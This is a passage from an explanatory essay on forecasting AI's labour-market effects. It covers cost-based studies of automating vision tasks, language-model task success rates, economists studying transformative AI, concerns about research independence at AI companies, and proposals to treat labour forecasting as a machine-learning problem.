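Svanberg and colleagues repeated this comparison across the economy. They picked out 420 tasks in O\*NET that a vision system might do. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a worker has to be, using thresholds such as the number of mistakes that would get someone fired. They used the answers to estimate the cost of an equally accurate system, and compared it with what firms of different sizes pay people for the work.

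They found that 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one worth automating. Measured by pay, firms would profit from automating 23% of vision work. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses, so the work worth automating accounts for about 0.4% of all pay.

| Assumption | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
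| Each system is worth twice as much as the worker | 30% |
| The most favourable change to any one cost | 33% |
| Small engineering team, with free data and computing | 49% |
| One system per task serves the whole economy | 88% |

The number of workers who share a system matters more than any other assumption in the table. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Falling costs expand automation only slowly, because most firms have so little of this work that costs must fall many times over before automating it is profitable.

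Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* forecasts two phases of automation. Firms would first automate the tasks that were already profitable to automate, causing significant disruption, and then slow down while they waited for lower costs or new ways to share systems. Even if costs halved every year, automation would remove at most 6% to 8% of pay for vision tasks in any later year. For comparison, American private employers eliminated about 11% of jobs a year between 2017 and 2019, before counting the new ones they created.

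Svanberg and colleagues tested their measures, which account for cost, against unemployment risk in different occupations from 2010 to 2020. The measures explained 10.9% of the variation, only slightly more than the 10.7% explained by the earlier scores from Arntz and colleagues, which ignored cost. But the new measures covered only vision, so the comparison may understate their value.

### How the 23% has aged

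In a later paper from Thompson's group, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimate that single firms would profitably automate 10.8% of vision work. The method changed, so the fall from 23% doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems as good as the worker, while Li and colleagues also let a firm buy a weaker system and keep people for the rest of the task.

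Most of the 10.8% comes from such partial automation, because accuracy gets much more expensive as it approaches perfection. Li and colleagues give the example of sorting images. With a small amount of training, a system replaces about 80% of the labour if it sorts images into two classes, such as sound and faulty, but only 35% if it sorts them into 500. A larger model with more data and training raises these shares to 91% and 75%. A firm with little of this work will often stop at the cheaper system.

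Sharing AI systems between firms changes the result even more than it did in 2024. If all firms in a narrowly defined industry use the same system for a task, it pays to automate 96.7% of vision work. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether firms can share systems.

In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues doubted that they could do so quickly. A program that finds broken bones in X-rays might not find cancer in ultrasound images, firms keep useful data to themselves, and sellers have to win over customers one at a time. The researchers also thought general-purpose models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely. One company they studied wanted to recognise its own spare parts from customers' photographs, and no outside developer was likely to have enough pictures of those parts.

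Those obstacles remain for unusual visual work, but a company that rents a general-purpose model already shares its development cost with many other customers. The 23% figure is still a reasonable estimate for firms that have to build their own vision systems at 2023 costs, but it is a poor guide to office work. Svanberg and colleagues noted that language skills carry over between settings far better than vision does.

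### A rising tide

The group has also tested what language models can do. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 models realistic examples of more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text. People experienced in each kind of work then rated the results from 1 to 9, as a manager might. A score of 7 meant the manager could use the work without edits.

The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and matched or beat an average worker half the time. The success rate ranged from about 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, not counting the physical work. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to more than 70% between spring 2024 and summer 2025.

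The results also bear on how suddenly AI could take over longer pieces of work. Earlier tests, mostly of programming, found that success fell steeply as tasks got longer, so a small improvement could bring many long tasks within reach at once. Mertens and colleagues call this a "crashing wave". In their own data, success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

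A rising tide gives workers and governments more warning but affects more kinds of work. If recent progress continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, which they treat as an upper bound. However, their raters judged how a manager would react to the work, so they could have missed errors that appear only when someone uses it. The models also didn't have to coordinate a whole project.

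### Economists who start from very capable AI

A few economists mainly study very capable AI. Anton Korinek, the best known, was a professor at the University of Virginia and directed its research programme on transformative AI. He told the *New York Times* that many economists avoid thinking about the most extreme scenarios, and he called this avoidance "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea". He sees worrying about the biggest risks as part of an economist's job.

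Korinek's recent work shows how technical knowledge enters an economic model. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), he described four feedback loops through which AI could speed up growth. Two of them, investing in more machines and having machines do research, are also part of Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth. In the other two, AI could improve itself by writing better AI software, which lets the same chips do more, and by designing better chips, which run more of that software.

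The size of these improvements to software and chips depends on how developers work, so economists have to learn this from developers or borrow their estimates. Korinek and Suh, for example, took the timelines in their wage scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton. If Hinton's dates are wrong, a wage forecast based on them would be wrong too, even if the mathematics is right.

Philip Trammell, who wrote a review of growth under transformative AI with Korinek, asks what people would buy once machines could make almost anything. Basil Halperin has looked for signs of such a future in financial markets. In a paper on AI and interest rates, he and his co-authors Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish start from the idea that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Borrowers then have to offer them more. In a standard growth model:

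real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

Here θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1 and impatience adds 1%, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, while expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Low long-term rates would suggest that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. Investors can be wrong, but this test lets economists compare technologists' forecasts with how people invest their own money.

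The 2025 NBER workshop on transformative AI brought more economists to the subject by letting them take the technology as given. It also let people who knew the technology question that assumption. Pascual Restrepo's model of wages assumed that computing power would keep growing, and Thompson used the history of chip prices in a co-written reply to ask whether it would.

### Economists inside AI companies

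Other economists have joined the companies that build AI. Peter McCrory leads economic research at Anthropic. Korinek, already a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, arranged to take leave from his university and join the company in 2026. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, leads a team that studies AI's effects on jobs and was hiring for it in August 2026, according to a German report, *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026).

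AI companies attract researchers mainly with their data. Public surveys record whether a firm uses AI, but the companies can see what people use it for. McCrory's studies of unemployment depend on records of how people use Claude. Lee points out that such records are usually private and thinks companies are unlikely to release them voluntarily. Company economists also see new models early and can question the people who build them.

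In return, their employer has some control over what they publish. Tom Cunningham's career shows this tension. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he has a doctorate in economics, taught in Stockholm, and worked at Facebook and Twitter before joining OpenAI's economic research team. He co-wrote a study there of how people use ChatGPT and left in September 2025.

Cunningham left OpenAI after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there, according to a WIRED report based on four anonymous sources and quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. In a parting message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. At least one other member of the team also left. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the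 company had to act as a responsible leader. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI had reportedly become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* gives much the same account. Both articles rely on WIRED, so they don't independently confirm WIRED's reporting. None of the accounts claims that OpenAI published false results.

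A company could still mislead the public without publishing anything false. Suppose its economists finish ten studies, and four of them find job losses. If the company releases the six reassuring studies and one of the other four, readers see one warning in seven instead of four in ten. Outsiders could check every published study and find nothing wrong, because they can't see the three the company withheld.

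Anthropic's record is more encouraging, though not conclusive. McCrory published evidence against the fastest version of his own chief executive's forecast, and his team also reported a fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, which is awkward for a company that sells AI. But his main finding, that AI has not raised unemployment, is good for Anthropic's business. One test of his independence would be whether Anthropic publishes as promptly if the same method starts to show large job losses.

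OpenAI has since opened a platform for what it calls independent voices. In *The future of the firm*, an essay there about how AI could change companies, Asirvatham and Mokski say that the views are their own and not OpenAI's. However, both work for OpenAI, so they are not independent of it.

Universities don't guarantee independence either. An AI laboratory run jointly by MIT and IBM funded "Beyond AI Exposure", and one of its authors worked for IBM. An unnamed technology company paid for part of Mertens and colleagues' study. But university researchers can usually publish without a funder's permission, and outsiders can repeat much of their work with public data.

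Cunningham now works at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. He studies how well AI performs on tasks of different lengths and how AI might improve itself. He can no longer see how people use ChatGPT, but his new employer does not sell AI. He has also moved from studying AI's effects to studying its abilities, which economists usually leave to others.

### Labour forecasts as a machine-learning problem

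In 2026, Lee also argued to machine-learning researchers at ICML, one of their main conferences, that predicting AI's effect on labour should be one of their core problems, not just a matter of ethics or policy.

The argument rests on a similarity between the two fields. A program that learns from old data can fail when the world changes, a problem machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Economists have long studied the same problem under the name "structural breaks", when relationships between economic figures stop holding. In both fields, predictions can also change what they predict. For example, if students avoid a profession because someone has forecast its end, the profession runs short of workers.

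Lee thinks machine-learning researchers, who know how to build benchmarks, could work with people from each occupation to test AI on realistic sequences of tasks. They could also organise forecasting competitions in which labour-market specialists choose the questions. Lee hopes these would do for labour forecasts what ImageNet, a shared collection of labelled pictures, did for computer vision.

Competitions would need a scoring rule that punishes false confidence. Lee suggests the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

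score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two people predict that employment in an occupation will fall, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%. If it falls, they score 0.01 and 0.16. If it rises, they score 0.81 and 0.36, so the more confident forecaster gets a much larger penalty for being wrong.

A more experimental method uses language models to simulate workers and firms. In one study that Lee describes, researchers simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers' decisions about whether to work, and checked the totals against census data. Researchers can use such simulations to explore conditions that have never existed, but Lee warns that the results may reflect the quirks of the language model more than the behaviour of real people.

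One of two objections Lee answers is that forecasts are unnecessary because markets will adjust by themselves. Lee replies that firms and workers already act on forecasts when they invest or retrain, so better forecasts would help markets work. Without careful forecasts, people would rely on sensational ones.

The other objection is that this work belongs to economists. Machine learning is good at predicting an outcome, such as which occupations will shrink, while economists have methods for finding out why. The cause matters for policy, because retraining people to work with AI won't help much if high interest rates eliminated their jobs. Lee agrees that economists' methods are necessary and wants the two fields to combine their methods. Lee also accepts that machine learning depends on past data and has trouble predicting conditions unlike any in that data.

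That last concession limits what machine learning can add. ImageNet let researchers test a program on thousands of separate pictures and try again the next day, but a forecast of employment in 2030 can be tested only once, after several years. Scoring hundreds of occupations separately would not provide hundreds of independent tests, because a single recession could hit most of them at once. Competitions would be more useful for the earlier steps, such as forecasting which tasks AI will be able to do next year and how many firms will use it for them, because those results arrive quickly.

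### How few is "few"?

There is no good count of researchers who understand both AI and labour markets, though people often describe them as rare. The largest group with a published headcount is Thompson's, which has about 110 researchers. He says about half are economists and half are computer scientists and engineers. The group is large by academic standards, but it consists of two kinds of specialist working together, not 110 people who each know both subjects.

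Authorship gives another rough measure. The group's studies of vision costs, partial automation and the rising tide have 21 author credits but only 13 different authors, and three people worked on all three studies. Elsewhere, Brynjolfsson co-wrote both the suitability rubric and the payroll study of young workers, and helped to organise both the NBER workshop and the July 2026 letter.

Machine-learning researchers have shown some interest for years. In 2018, ICLR, a major conference in the field, hosted an invited talk on work by Brynjolfsson and Mitchell. But in 2026 Lee was still calling for dedicated conference sessions. Lee also says that grants for studying AI and labour go largely to economists, and recommends that people from both fields write papers together and review each other's work.

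Few people therefore seem to lead this research or know both subjects in depth, but more contribute to joint projects. A mixed team can work without anyone trained in both fields, as long as each side understands enough to notice when the other makes a bad assumption.

### Whether both kinds of knowledge lead to better forecasts

Researchers with the same training can still disagree. Korinek and Daron Acemoglu are both economists who study AI. Korinek told Clearer Thinking that they estimate its effect in much the same way, by multiplying the share of tasks affected by the saving on each. Yet in 2023 Korinek and his co-authors predicted that AI would add 1.5% a year to growth over the following decade, while he quotes Acemoglu's figure as 0.07%.

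Korinek's explanation is that Acemoglu put two small numbers into the formula, based on what AI could do at the time. Korinek's example of AI writing a $100,000 consultant's report for $5,000, a saving of 95%, shows how much those numbers matter. He estimates that purely mental work makes up 10% to 20% of the economy, so a 95% saving on all of it would raise productivity by 9.5% to 19%, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%. Both men could accept this calculation and still disagree about whether AI will do such work well enough. Korinek reached his 1.5% figure differently, and it also included faster innovation.

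Researchers with unusually good technical knowledge also disagree about how AI will progress. Thompson attributes about 80% of the improvement in larger models to extra computing power. He compares this with replacing a Model T with a Lexus and then a Ferrari, each better but far more expensive, and concludes that developers can't keep making such increases for ever. Korinek thinks AI is probably close to being able to improve itself. The rapid fall in AI prices doesn't settle the disagreement, because a given level of ability can get cheaper every year while the most advanced models get more expensive to build.

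These researchers expect AI to have large effects on work eventually, and disagree mainly about when. Thompson thinks AI will spread more slowly than technology companies predict, but that firms will see larger productivity gains once they have reorganised. Brynjolfsson said in 2026 that he doesn't expect the gains to take decades this time. Rock thought that AI had not yet affected the labour market but soon would.

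Contact with the other field can also change a researcher's mind. Cunningham recalls that he used to argue at OpenAI that demand for online freelancers showed what artificial workers would be worth, and that this demand wasn't enormous. He now thinks the comparison failed because much freelance work is of lower quality than the work well-paid people do over the internet. He had studied the economics of AI for two years before he asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can.

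None of this shows that people who know both fields forecast better. Simon misjudged the speed of AI, Frey and Osborne misjudged which tasks would prove hardest, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell did not foresee how soon machines would learn to reason. Their mistakes were mostly about the technology, even though Simon was an expert in it and each pair included one. They distinguished tasks from jobs more carefully than many other forecasters did, but such care is hard to score.

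Once the results for 2030 come in, the survey by Karger and colleagues may offer a small test of whether the 24 economists who work on AI made better forecasts than the others. But not all economists who work on AI understand how it works, so a fairer test would also include their predictions of what AI will be able to do.
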